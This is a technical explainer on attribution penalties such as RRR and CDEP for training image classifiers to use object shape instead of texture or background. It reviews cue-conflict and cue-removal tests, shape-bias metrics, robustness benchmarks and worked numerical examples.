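# Training image classifiers to use shape rather than texture by penalising attributions

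## What classifiers learn from images, and what an attribution is

Attribution penalties are a family of methods for training image classifiers, which are programs that assign an image a label such as "cat" or "truck". An attribution is a score for how much a pixel, a region or a group of features contributed to a classifier's output on one image. The penalty is an extra term in the training objective that grows when those scores fall on features the designer distrusts, such as colour, texture, background or fine detail. Designers hope that the classifier will then rely on the shape of objects and make fewer errors on images unlike those in its training set.

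Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations are Useful*, proposed one such method, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), and reported that it could shift a network from colour towards shape. They tested this on images of handwritten digits, with a different colour for each digit, a task they call a toy example. Photographs of animals and vehicles are a harder case, because a network can also use fur, paint and scenery, and they need separate evidence.

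### How a network comes to use a cue

Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks. A convolution slides a small grid of numbers, the kernel, across the image. At each position it multiplies those numbers by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. A kernel with positive numbers on its left side and negative ones on its right gives a large output wherever a bright area lies to the left of a dark one, so its outputs, which together form a feature map, mark one kind of vertical edge. Later layers apply kernels to the feature maps of earlier layers, so they respond to larger and more complicated patterns. The last stage computes one score per class and turns the scores into probabilities.

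A network's weights are the numbers in its kernels and its other adjustable numbers, and training means finding good values for them. A loss function measures how wrong the output is on each training image. This is usually cross-entropy, which for one image equals −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigned to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Gradient descent calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the average loss, moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. Most experiments in this field use ImageNet, a photograph collection with more than a million training images in 1,000 classes.

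The loss depends only on the label and the output, so any property of the image that helps to predict the label will lower it, whether or not that property belongs to the object. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy dataset of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). A small network without convolutions learned the position rule. It did well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed. Testing on images from the same source as the training data cannot show which rule a network has learned, because all three give the correct labels.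 Cross-entropy adds to the problem because once one simple rule gives the correct labels with high probability, the loss is close to zero and gradient descent can reduce it little further.

Convolutions would have blocked that shortcut, since a kernel responds in the same way wherever a pattern appears, but they don't block many others. The same review describes a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise hospitals, for example from a metal token in one hospital's scans, and that performed poorly on scans from new hospitals. In the skin-cancer photographs that Rieger and colleagues used, about half of the benign images contained a coloured patch and none of the cancerous ones did, and an ordinary network learned to treat the patch as a sign of a benign lesion. The token and the patch are both spurious cues, features that predict the label in the training data but not where the model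 will be used. A planted cue is a spurious cue that experimenters add on purpose so that they can measure its use.

Texture is a less clear-cut case than a hospital token, because elephant skin is part of an elephant and, in most photographs, good evidence of one. In *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) trained networks to discard local patterns. They concede that this may reduce accuracy on familiar images when those patterns truly predict the label, but argue that local patterns are less dependable than large-scale structure once the images change. Whether a designer should distrust texture therefore depends on where the classifier will be used.

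### Shape, texture, colour, background and fine detail

The best-known picture in this field is a cat with elephant skin, which Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* by combining a photograph of a cat with a close-up of elephant hide. Researchers call such hybrids cue-conflict images. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with 50 layers, labelled the original photograph "tabby cat" with 71.1% probability and the hybrid "Indian elephant" with 63.9%. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues define shape as the set of contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including contours inside the outline. They define texture as a region with the same statistics throughout, like hide, gravel or fur. Objects can also form a texture when many appear side by side, like a wall of bottles.

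Background is whatever surrounds the object. In the standard example, nearly all the cows in the training set stand on grass, so a classifier can detect cows well by detecting grass, but this fails for a cow on a beach. Wang and colleagues give a similar example, in which photographers tend to find sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land, so the water predicts the species. Colour helps distinguish a lemon from a lime, which have much the same outline and differ mainly in hue.

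Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness changes across an image, and fine detail has high spatial frequency. In a photograph of a black cat on a pale sofa, the hairs and whiskers are high-frequency, while the dark mass of the cat against the sofa is low-frequency. Blurring the photograph removes the hairs and leaves the mass.

Texture, background, colour and fine detail are distinct cues, though they can overlap. Grass is both background and texture, whereas elephant skin is texture on the object. A mask marks which pixels are relevant, usually those of the object, so it can separate a cow from the grass but not the cow's outline from its hide. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that in cue-conflict images the borrowed texture covers the background as well as the object.

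Outlines also contain high frequencies, because a sharp edge is an abrupt change in brightness. Burgert and colleagues measured this overlap by smoothing 800 ImageNet photographs in various ways and scoring how much texture and shape remained, with the untouched image at 1. Gaussian blur cut the texture score to 0.35 but also reduced the shape score to 0.66. A bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces and largely spares strong edges, kept shape at 0.80 but left more texture, at 0.52. None of their filters removed texture without also reducing shape. Colour can also occur without texture or fine detail, as on a plain red wall. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues found that networks recognised greyscale versions of object photographs about as well as the originals, so removing colour can leave the other cues largely usable. Penalising one of these features therefore does not penalise the others,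 and success in reducing a classifier's reliance on backgrounds is weak evidence that the same method will reduce its reliance on textures such as fur.

### The input gradient and two relatives

The simplest attribution is the input gradient: the derivative of the model's output, or of its loss, with respect to each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduce it through a classifier whose score is just a weighted sum of pixels, and a three-pixel image is enough to show how that works. Let the first two pixels lie on a cow and the third on grass, with brightness 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Let the score for "cow" be

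S = 0.5x₁ + 1.0x₂ + 3.0x₃

which comes to 0.4 + 0.6 + 1.5 = 2.5. The input gradient is (0.5, 1.0, 3.0). Brightening the grass pixel by 0.1 raises the score by 0.3, and the same change to the first cow pixel raises it by only 0.05. The largest attribution has landed on the grass. A mask of (1, 1, 0), with 1 for relevant pixels, exposes this automatically, and a penalty can then charge the network for the 3.0. The 2017 method RRR, short for "right for the right reasons", does so by squaring gradients of this kind wherever the mask says a pixel is irrelevant.

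A deep network's score is not a weighted sum, so its gradient changes from image to image. If the score above had an extra term 4x₁x₂, its derivative with respect to the first pixel would be 0.5 + 4x₂, which is 2.9 here but would be 0.5 if the second pixel were black. Simonyan and colleagues therefore treat the gradient as a straight-line approximation that holds only close to one image. For their saliency maps, they take the gradient's magnitude at each pixel or, for colour images, the largest magnitude among the channels. The computation closely resembles the one used in training, except that it differentiates with respect to the pixels instead of the weights.

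Pixel-level gradient maps tend to be noisy, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes, and Grad-CAM gives a smoother but coarser picture. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) takes the gradient of a class score with respect to each feature map in the last convolutional layer and averages it over all positions to get one weight per feature map. It then sums the weighted feature maps and sets negative values to zero. For VGG, a widely used older network, the resulting heat map has only 14 by 14 cells.

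The method of integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), accumulates gradients along a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real image. The attributions add up to the output at the image minus the output at the baseline. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) restates this property under the name completeness. For the three-pixel weighted sum, the attributions are 0.4, 0.6 and 1.5. If the grass pixel were black, its attribution would be zero, even though its input gradient would still be 3.0.

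Each of these methods gives one number per location. Those numbers can show whether a classifier relied on a cow or on the field behind it, but not whether the pixels along a cat's flank mattered because of the fur or the outline. Rieger and colleagues observe that in the digit images a single pixel can carry only colour, and shape appears only in groups of pixels, so they score groups.

### Three kinds of robustness

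A classifier is robust if it stays accurate when the images change, which can happen in several ways. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, formally define robustness to two kinds of change. Let f be a classifier and x an image with correct label y. Corruption robustness is an average-case measure, the probability that f(c(x)) = y, averaged over a set of corruptions c such as noise or fog. Adversarial robustness is a worst-case measure, the lowest probability that f(x + δ) = y when an opponent chooses the alteration δ to suit that particular classifier, within a small size limit.

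The standard test set for corruptions is ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet's validation photographs at five levels of severity. The kinds include noise, blur, weather effects such as snow and frost, and digital faults such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Adversarial robustness has no equivalent fixed set, because the altered images must be computed separately for each model. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) measured it with a 40-step attack that could change each pixel value by at most 0.5 on a scale of 255. The limit was low because networks without special training fail so easily.

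The third kind is robustness to distribution shift, a difference between the training images and those met in use. Four test sets commonly stand for it:

- ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unmodified photographs in 200 classes. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded a large number of images and kept only ones that ResNet-50 got wrong. Despite the "A", which stands for adversarial, nobody altered the pictures.
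- ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 classes, among them paintings, cartoons, embroidery, toys and tattoos. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected them mostly from Flickr.
- ImageNet-Sketch, from Wang and colleagues, contains 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.
- ObjectNet contains 50,000 photographs in 313 classes, which paid workers took in their own homes with randomly assigned backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, in *ObjectNet*, found that leading classifiers of 2012 to 2018 performed 40 to 45% worse on it than on ImageNet. Only 113 of the classes also occur in ImageNet, and these hold 18,574 images according to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022).

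These sets test different things. Sketches remove colour and most natural texture, so a classifier that uses shape is most likely to improve there. ObjectNet keeps objects' texture and colour but changes the setting and the angle, and an unusual angle also changes the outline. Gains on one kind of test may not carry over to another. *The Many Faces of Robustness* reports that training on artificially altered images improved accuracy on ImageNet-R, but when classifiers trained on North American shopfronts were tested on French ones, error rates roughly doubled whichever of these alterations the training had used.

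### The proposal as a chain of three claims

The case for attribution penalties rests on three claims, and each needs its own test.

The first is that the penalty changes attributions. This is almost automatic on the training images, because training directly optimises for smaller penalised scores. It is less certain on new images, or with a different attribution method from the one used in the penalty.

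The second is that a change in attributions means a change in how the classifier uses cues. Suppose the cow score rises with the brightness of a grass pixel up to 0.3 and is flat above that. At 0.5 the gradient with respect to the pixel is zero, so a gradient penalty on it is also zero, but blacking out the pixel would still lower the score. There is some evidence that this mismatch between attribution and use matters in practice. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on medical images with several methods that use masks. The methods altered the attribution maps and improved accuracy under distribution shift, but the models whose maps agreed best with the experts' masks did not reliably generalise best.

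The third claim is that greater use of shape makes classifiers more robust. Much of its popularity comes from work by Geirhos, Michaelis and their co-authors, whose network trained on repainted photographs both favoured shape and coped better with most kinds of image distortion. Finding both effects in one network does not establish that favouring shape caused the robustness. Burgert and colleagues also stress that "use" is ambiguous, because the cue a network follows when shape and texture disagree need not be the cue whose removal lowers its accuracy most.

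## Tests of whether a classifier uses shape or texture

Experimenters can test whether a classifier uses a cue by setting that cue against another, removing it, or showing it alone. These tests often give conflicting results for the same network, so the claim that a penalty has made a network "use shape" depends on which test the network's designers ran.

### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos and colleagues first tested networks on images with some cues removed. They collected 160 colour photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday classes, including animals, vehicles and household objects. Networks did much worse than people when the photographs were turned into black silhouettes, and the gap was even wider on line drawings of the edges. The networks may have failed because they needed texture, or because they had trained only on photographs and networks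 tend to fail on any unfamiliar kind of image, whichever cue it lacks. The researchers therefore wanted images that looked more like photographs and combined the shape of one class with the texture of another.

The test images come from style transfer, which repaints one image in the style of another. It takes a content image (say, a cat), a style image (elephant hide) and a trained convolutional network. The network's feature maps record what appears where in an image. Style transfer keeps these maps for the content image, but for the style image it keeps only how strongly each pair of maps responds together, averaged over all positions. These averages, known as Gram matrices, describe the hide's texture but not where each wrinkle is. Gradient descent then adjusts the pixels of a new image until its feature maps resemble the cat's and its Gram matrices resemble the hide's.

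The textures came from 48 photographs, three per class. Animal textures were mostly close-ups of skin or fur, and textures for manufactured objects showed many copies of the object side by side. The researchers kept only object and texture photographs that all four of their test networks classified correctly, because a network that can't recognise a texture by itself can't show a preference for it. They made 1,280 of the 7,680 possible combinations, five for every pairing of a shape class with a texture class. The analysis excludes the 80 images whose shape and texture come from the same class, leaving 1,200.

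Ten people viewed the whole set. In each trial, a fixation square appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by the image for 200 milliseconds (the paper's main text gives 300, but its total trial length fits 200). Visual noise then appeared for 200 milliseconds, to limit further processing in the brain and make the comparison with networks fairer. After that, the observer had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The researchers gave instructions that favoured neither shape nor texture, and told observers that there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, they mapped the 1,000 ImageNet classes onto the same 16 categories.

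When people classified an image by its shape or its texture, they chose the shape class 95.9% of the time. The figure was lower for four standard convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, at 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Networks that were much deeper, wider or more compact also favoured texture, as did one trained on a different photograph collection.

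Two control experiments tested the human result. In the first, ten new observers told to ignore texture responded almost exactly as the original group had. Another ten, told to ignore shape, still chose it in roughly 70% of cases. In the second, 32 people saw texture-filled silhouettes on a plain white background. The participants again favoured shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker than before.

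### What the shape-bias ratio leaves out

Let n_s be the number of conflict images that a model assigns to the shape class and n_t the number that it assigns to the texture class. Then

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

The calculation excludes images that the model assigns to any other class. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) therefore also reports cue accuracy, the share of all conflict images that a model classifies by either cue. Three invented networks, each tested on 1,200 images, show why both measures are necessary.

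| Network | Shape class | Texture class | Neither | Shape bias | Cue accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 240 | 720 | 240 | 25% | 80% |
| B | 24 | 72 | 1,104 | 25% | 8% |
| C | 240 | 240 | 720 | 50% | 40% |

A and B have the same shape bias, although B fails on nearly every image. C has twice the shape bias of A but classifies no more images by shape. If C were network A after training with an attribution penalty, its designers could truthfully report that shape bias had doubled, even though the network had only become worse at recognising textures.

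### Preference in a conflict and reliance on a cue

Burgert and colleagues accept these counts but dispute the conclusions drawn from them. They argue that style transfer carries over more than texture. A boat repainted with the texture of chairs also acquires chair colours and fragments of chair outline, and a network that responds to the fragments is counted as using texture. They also argue that a texture that fills the background as well as the object has an advantage over the shape, because convolutional networks pool local evidence from the whole image. Finally, they suspect that the icons on the response screen, which were simple silhouettes, biased people towards choosing by shape.

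Their main point is that preferring a cue differs from relying on it. When shape and texture conflict, a network may classify an image by one cue because that cue is conspicuous in those images, even if the network would do nearly as well without it on ordinary photographs. They measure reliance by weakening one cue at a time and recording how far accuracy falls.

For this they chose 800 photographs in the same 16 classes, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. They cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up the parts of objects, which they call local shape. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter and removed colour by converting to greyscale. Twenty people classified the images by choosing from written class names instead of icons, and each person saw only one version of any photograph.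 The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
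| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

EfficientNet and ConvNeXtV2 are newer convolutional networks. ViT is a vision transformer. It cuts the image into patches and combines information from all of them at each layer. CLIP trains an image network to match pictures with their captions.

Shuffling the pieces of an image leaves the texture inside each piece intact, so a network that classified mainly by texture should lose little accuracy. The basic ResNet-50 kept only 28% of its accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. The architecture doesn't determine this dependence, since the same ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62% of its accuracy. CLIP came closest to the human figures.

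The shuffling result is good evidence against a pure texture account, but comparing the columns is less reliable because the treatments differ in strength. On the researchers' scale for scoring filters, the 6 by 6 shuffle cut shape to 0.18, whereas the bilateral filter left about half of the texture. Shuffling also adds straight seams that photographs don't contain. Some of the larger loss may therefore come from a harsher treatment. The researchers found similar patterns with Gaussian blur, which removes more texture than the bilateral filter.

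Texture also mattered more in a harder task. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 kept on average 62% of its accuracy after texture smoothing and 24% after the 6 by 6 shuffle. The 62% may be lower than the 80% in the table because the classes are finer or because the earlier photographs were chosen to be easy. The network still relied more on local shape than on texture in 88% of classes. It relied unusually little on local shape for some classes, including zebra, spider's web and stone wall.

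The pattern changes again outside everyday photographs. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on five sets of aerial and satellite images and five sets of medical images. Smoothing texture substantially reduced performance on all the aerial and satellite sets, where classes such as farmland are largely defined by their surface. On most of the medical sets, removing colour caused the most striking drop. In tasks like these, a penalty on texture or colour could stop a classifier from using the main evidence.

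These results are consistent with the original counts. A ResNet-50 can choose the texture class in 78% of decided conflicts and still keep 80% of its accuracy when texture is smoothed, because the two experiments measure different things. An attribution penalty could change either result without changing the other.

### Showing each cue by itself

People in the original experiment may have chosen shape partly because they couldn't recognise the texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 22 people to name both the shape class and the texture class of cue-conflict images. They got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. Observers in the original study had recognised nearly all of the texture photographs before style transfer, so style transfer probably made many of the textures hard to recognise.

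Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, in which each image contains only one cue. Ten of its 20 classes have a distinctive shape, such as hourglass and iPod, and the other ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberry, cheetah and brain coral. Each class has 300 source images, for a total of 6,000. To make a shape image, they isolated the object with a segmentation program, blurred its interior to suppress texture, and drew the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, they cut patches of four sizes from inside the object, away from its boundary, and rearranged them. They then discarded bad results by hand, but the main tests led to the same conclusions without this step.

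Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among raters, and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When people labelled the images, kappa was 0.98 for the new shape images and 0.80 for the new texture images. For the old images, it was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. Accuracy was also higher for the new images, at 99% for shape and 87% for texture.

The scoring is also new. Reducing ImageNet's 1,000 classes to a short list can distort a network's answer: if its first choice is "rabbit" and its second "cat", leaving rabbit off the list turns a mistake into a correct response. REFINED-BIAS instead uses the position of the correct class in the network's full ranking. If that position is r_i for image i, and there are N images, then

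sensitivity = (1/N) × (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_N)

The correct class scores 1 if ranked first, 0.5 if second and 0.01 if hundredth, so three images with those ranks would give a sensitivity of about 0.50. The researchers compute sensitivity separately for shape and texture. They also report shape preference, which is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the shape and texture sensitivities.

The new scores reorder some networks drastically. Kim and colleagues compared 32 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in training, including these four:

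| Training | Cue-conflict shape bias | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Modern recipe with mixed and masked images | 20% | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Ordinary and stylised images | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Adversarial, with large alterations | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

Adversarial training means training on images altered to cause errors. The network in the last row has the highest shape bias of the 32 on the old test but the lowest shape sensitivity on the new one. Its low sensitivity may partly reflect weaker recognition in general, as both sensitivities tended to rise with ImageNet accuracy. Even so, like the invented network C, it has a high ratio that does not come from being good at shape. By contrast, the modern recipe gives a low ratio but high sensitivity to both cues.

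The two tests also rank architectures differently. Swin, a transformer that combines information within small windows before combining it across the image, has higher shape sensitivity than a plain ViT on REFINED-BIAS but a lower shape bias on the old test. Compressing a network by storing its weights with fewer bits lowers its ImageNet accuracy but, oddly, raises its shape bias on the old test. On REFINED-BIAS, the compressed network is less sensitive to both shape and texture.

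One check on the new scores uses BagNets, networks that process only small patches of an image and so can't detect a whole outline. The version limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels has a shape sensitivity of 0.05 and a texture sensitivity of 0.72, about as expected.

REFINED-BIAS also has weaknesses. Kim and colleagues validated it largely by checking whether training methods that should encourage the use of shape raised the shape preference. All four groups of such methods did, though some groups contained only three networks. On the old test, only one of the four groups shifted significantly towards shape, and the modern training recipes with mixed and masked images shifted towards texture. The result also depends on the choice of classes. When the researchers switched to classes without one dominant cue, none of the four groups differed significantly from the baseline. The shape images,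 which are white contours on black, are also unlike the photographs that the networks trained on, though the convolutional networks named the right class out of 1,000 for 46% of them on average. And because no image contains both cues, the "shape preference" compares how well a network recognises objects by shape, such as hourglasses, with how well it recognises others by texture, such as strawberries, and can't show which cue the network would use if the two conflicted.

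### The arrangement of parts

A network could label a line drawing of an elephant from the trunk alone, without using how the parts fit together. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) rules this out with pairs of images made from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another.

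The pairs come from a diffusion model, a program that turns random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at each step. At every step the program estimates the noise twice, once with the pieces in the first order and once in the second. It rearranges the second estimate into the first order, adds the two estimates together and uses the sum to update the picture. The picture gradually becomes a plausible image of one animal in the first order and of the other animal in the second. The set has 72 pairs from nine animal classes. A pair counts as correct only if the network labels both images correctly, which random guessing would achieve about once in 81 attempts.

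Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks. ResNet-50 solved 16.7% of the pairs and a ViT trained on labelled images solved 23.6%. SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained on images with captions, solved 77.8%, although its ImageNet accuracy was lower than the ViT's (75.0% against 76.4%). EVA-CLIP, also trained on images with captions, matched SigLIP's score, and DINOv2, trained on images without labels, solved 61.1%. The best networks approached the human score. BagNets solved between 1% and 6%, so it is unlikely that networks succeed by relying on small clues at the seams between pieces.

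To find the mechanism, the researchers also restricted each patch in a middle layer of DINOv2 to information from patches at most one or two steps away, and the score dropped sharply. When they instead allowed only information from farther away, the score barely changed. So the network's success on these images depends on comparing distant parts. The ViT with the low score depended less on such comparisons.

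Training on stylised images, adversarial training and a method that keeps only the strongest activations in each layer all increased shape bias substantially, but brought small gains or none on the anagrams. Across all the networks, shape bias and anagram scores correlate at 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. The anagrams are painted animals that one diffusion model could produce, which limits how far the exact percentages apply to photographs. The contrast between the two scores is better supported because it appears in several families of networks.

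In the same study, Doshi and colleagues isolated the effect of background texture by erasing the borrowed texture outside the object in cue-conflict images, leaving the object unchanged. Their shape bias score, corrected for shape accuracy, rose consistently and substantially across the 86 networks, even though the networks had not changed. Erasing the elephant hide around a cat removes much of the evidence for "elephant" but none of the evidence for "cat". The gain was about as large as the gain ordinary networks get from training on stylised images.

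A penalty that trains a network to ignore everything outside the object would also make it ignore the hide around the cat. That alone could raise its shape bias, even if it still classified the cat by the hide on its body. To detect this, an experimenter would need to erase the background from the test images and compare the network's results before and after training with the penalty.

### Newer transformers and vision-language models

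Vision-language models, which pass the output of an image network to a language model, score between the older networks and people on the cue-conflict test. Gavrikov and colleagues gave such models the original images and asked them to choose among the 16 classes by letter. Shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. When the models wrote short captions instead, most scored between 54.1% and 73.2%, with one outlier at 38.2%. For models that could do both tasks, shape bias averaged 61.6% with multiple choice and 63.9% with captions, and cue accuracy was 78.9% and 71.0% respectively. CLIP's image network, which many of these models contain, scores about 60% alone. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about the frontier models in use at the end of 2026.

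The wording of the prompt changes a vision-language model's shape bias. Prompts found by automated search moved the shape bias of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, between 49% and 72%, with little effect on cue accuracy and no change to the model's weights. Shape bias therefore describes a vision-language model together with its prompt, and a comparison between two models needs the same prompt for both.

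Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, report that neural networks of every kind typically have a shape bias of 20 to 40%. That fits the older ImageNet networks but not the vision-language models above. They train a network on images that start out blurred, low in contrast and nearly colourless, and sharpen over the course of training, to imitate how human eyesight develops from birth to age 25. On a collection of 1.5 million photographs, this raised the shape bias of ResNet-50 from 34% to 90%, about the level of young children. A milder schedule reached 70% with slightly better accuracy than ordinary training. Gradually increasing only the contrast produced a shape bias of 73%, while gradually increasing only the sharpness produced 41%.

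Lu and colleagues then tested networks on IllusionBench, a harder shape benchmark in which the elements of a scene together form a large hidden shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the hidden shape in 8.7% of images. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised images named it in 14.3%, despite having shown a high shape bias on the older test. Even when prompted to look for the shape, Llama 4 Scout named it in 12.5% of images, GPT-4o in 15.2% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21.2%. The best network trained with the developmental schedule reached 36.2%. Most of the other models named the scene instead in around 60% of images.

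Studies from 2026 also gave mixed results. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined whether the internal activations of recent transformers separate objects from their surroundings. In several models, randomising the textures did not reduce this ability, which is evidence that shape is enough for that task, but not that the models ignore texture when they assign labels. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard image networks still mostly followed texture on a new set of small conflict images, and that adding guidance from language during training shifted them towards shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) found that the balance between shape and texture varied strongly between object categories, so an average can hide large differences.

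### The case for keeping the cue-conflict score

Despite these problems, the cue-conflict test covers a case that the alternatives leave out, in which a cue is present but points to the wrong class. A removal test can estimate how well a classifier copes with a cow on a beach, where the usual grass is missing, but not with a camel on grass, where the grass is misleading. A network might do well without a cue and still rely on it when it misleads, and designers who distrust a cue usually worry about both cases.

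Some of the objections also matter less when comparing two versions of one network. The choice of icons affected only the human observers. Leaked outlines and illegible textures are the same for both versions, so they can't by themselves create a difference between them, although they can make a difference harder to interpret. Doshi and colleagues criticise the score but still regard it as a useful comparative diagnostic of which cue a model prefers. The images are public, and results for people and many networks are available for comparison.

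The ratio can mislead even in such a comparison, but experimenters can avoid this by reporting n_s and n_t separately, since they already have both. If a penalty works as intended, n_s should rise, including on images with the background texture erased. A fall in n_t alone would mean that the network had lost texture recognition without getting better at recognising shape.

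## How an attribution penalty enters training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights only to reduce its prediction loss. An attribution penalty adds a second term, and Rieger and colleagues write the combined objective as

prediction loss + λ × explanation error

The explanation error measures how far the network's attributions are from the scores the designer wants, and λ (lambda) sets how much that error counts. Suppose network A has a prediction loss of 0.10 and an explanation error of 0.50, while network B has 0.15 and 0.05. Without the penalty, A has the lower loss. Once λ exceeds about 0.11, B has the lower total loss, so training is pushed towards B despite its worse predictions.

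### What the designer supplies

The designer first has to specify which features the penalty applies to, usually with a mask for each image. Experts can draw masks by hand, but this is expensive, so Rieger and colleagues also use automatic rules, such as one that finds coloured patches in skin photographs because they don't look like skin.

Each marked group also needs a target score, usually zero, meaning that the group should contribute nothing. In an experiment on predicting reoffending, however, Rieger and colleagues pushed a network to give more importance to defendants' race, so that it could learn how race was related to the other features. They point out that wrong targets will produce a wrong model, just as wrong class labels do.

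The last choice is λ. Designers normally train with several values and keep the one with the best accuracy on held-out validation images. But if those images contain the same spurious cue as the training images, a network that uses the cue will do well on them, so this procedure will favour a weak penalty. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, instead recommend raising λ until the two terms of the objective are about the same size. In their tests, missing this balance by a factor of ten made little difference to accuracy. A much larger λ made the prediction loss negligible relative to the penalty, and the network did no better than guessing. They mostly used λ = 1,000, but that number depends on the scale of the attributions and doesn't carry over to other methods. Rieger and colleagues tried fixed values from 0.1 to 10,000, and suggest that tying λ to the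 size of the prediction loss might make training more stable.

### RRR: penalising the input gradient

The method of Ross and colleagues is RRR, which penalises input gradients. Its mask A has a 1 for each irrelevant pixel and a 0 for each relevant one, the reverse of the mask in the earlier cow example. For one image, let p₁ to p_K be the probabilities that the network gives to the K classes, and let T be the sum of their logarithms:

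T = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_K

The derivative ∂T/∂x_d measures how T responds to a small change in pixel d. RRR multiplies this derivative by the mask, squares it and adds up the results:

R = Σ_d (A_d × ∂T/∂x_d)²

The complete objective is the cross-entropy, plus λ times R summed over the training images, plus a small standard penalty on large weights.

The three-pixel cow classifier shows what R does. Its score was S = 0.5x₁ + 1.0x₂ + 3.0x₃, with the third pixel on grass, and the example image scored 2.5. With two classes, "cow" and "not cow", the probability of "cow" is p = 1/(1 + e^(−S)), or 0.92. The derivative of T with respect to S is 1 − 2p = −0.85. Multiplying this by the grass pixel's weight of 3.0 gives −2.5, and squaring gives a penalty of about 6.5. The cow pixels add nothing because their mask values are zero. If the grass weight fell to 0.3, the penalty would drop to 0.02.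 The probability of "cow" would fall to 0.76, but training could restore it by raising the weights on the cow pixels.

Ross and colleagues chose logarithms because they worked best in practice. The reason may be that the derivative of the probability itself with respect to S is p(1 − p), which is only 0.07 in this example and shrinks towards zero as the network grows more confident. A penalty based on it would therefore be weakest for the most confident predictions. The summed logarithms avoid this, but with two classes their derivative is 1 − 2p, so the penalty is zero when the network is exactly undecided.

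The training loss could instead reward large gradients on the relevant pixels. Ross and colleagues decided against this because a good classifier often has small gradients there too, when an image is far from the boundary between classes, and because nobody knows in advance how large the gradients should be. They also preferred a penalty to deleting the masked pixels, since masks can be inaccurate and a penalty still lets the network use a pixel that turns out to matter.

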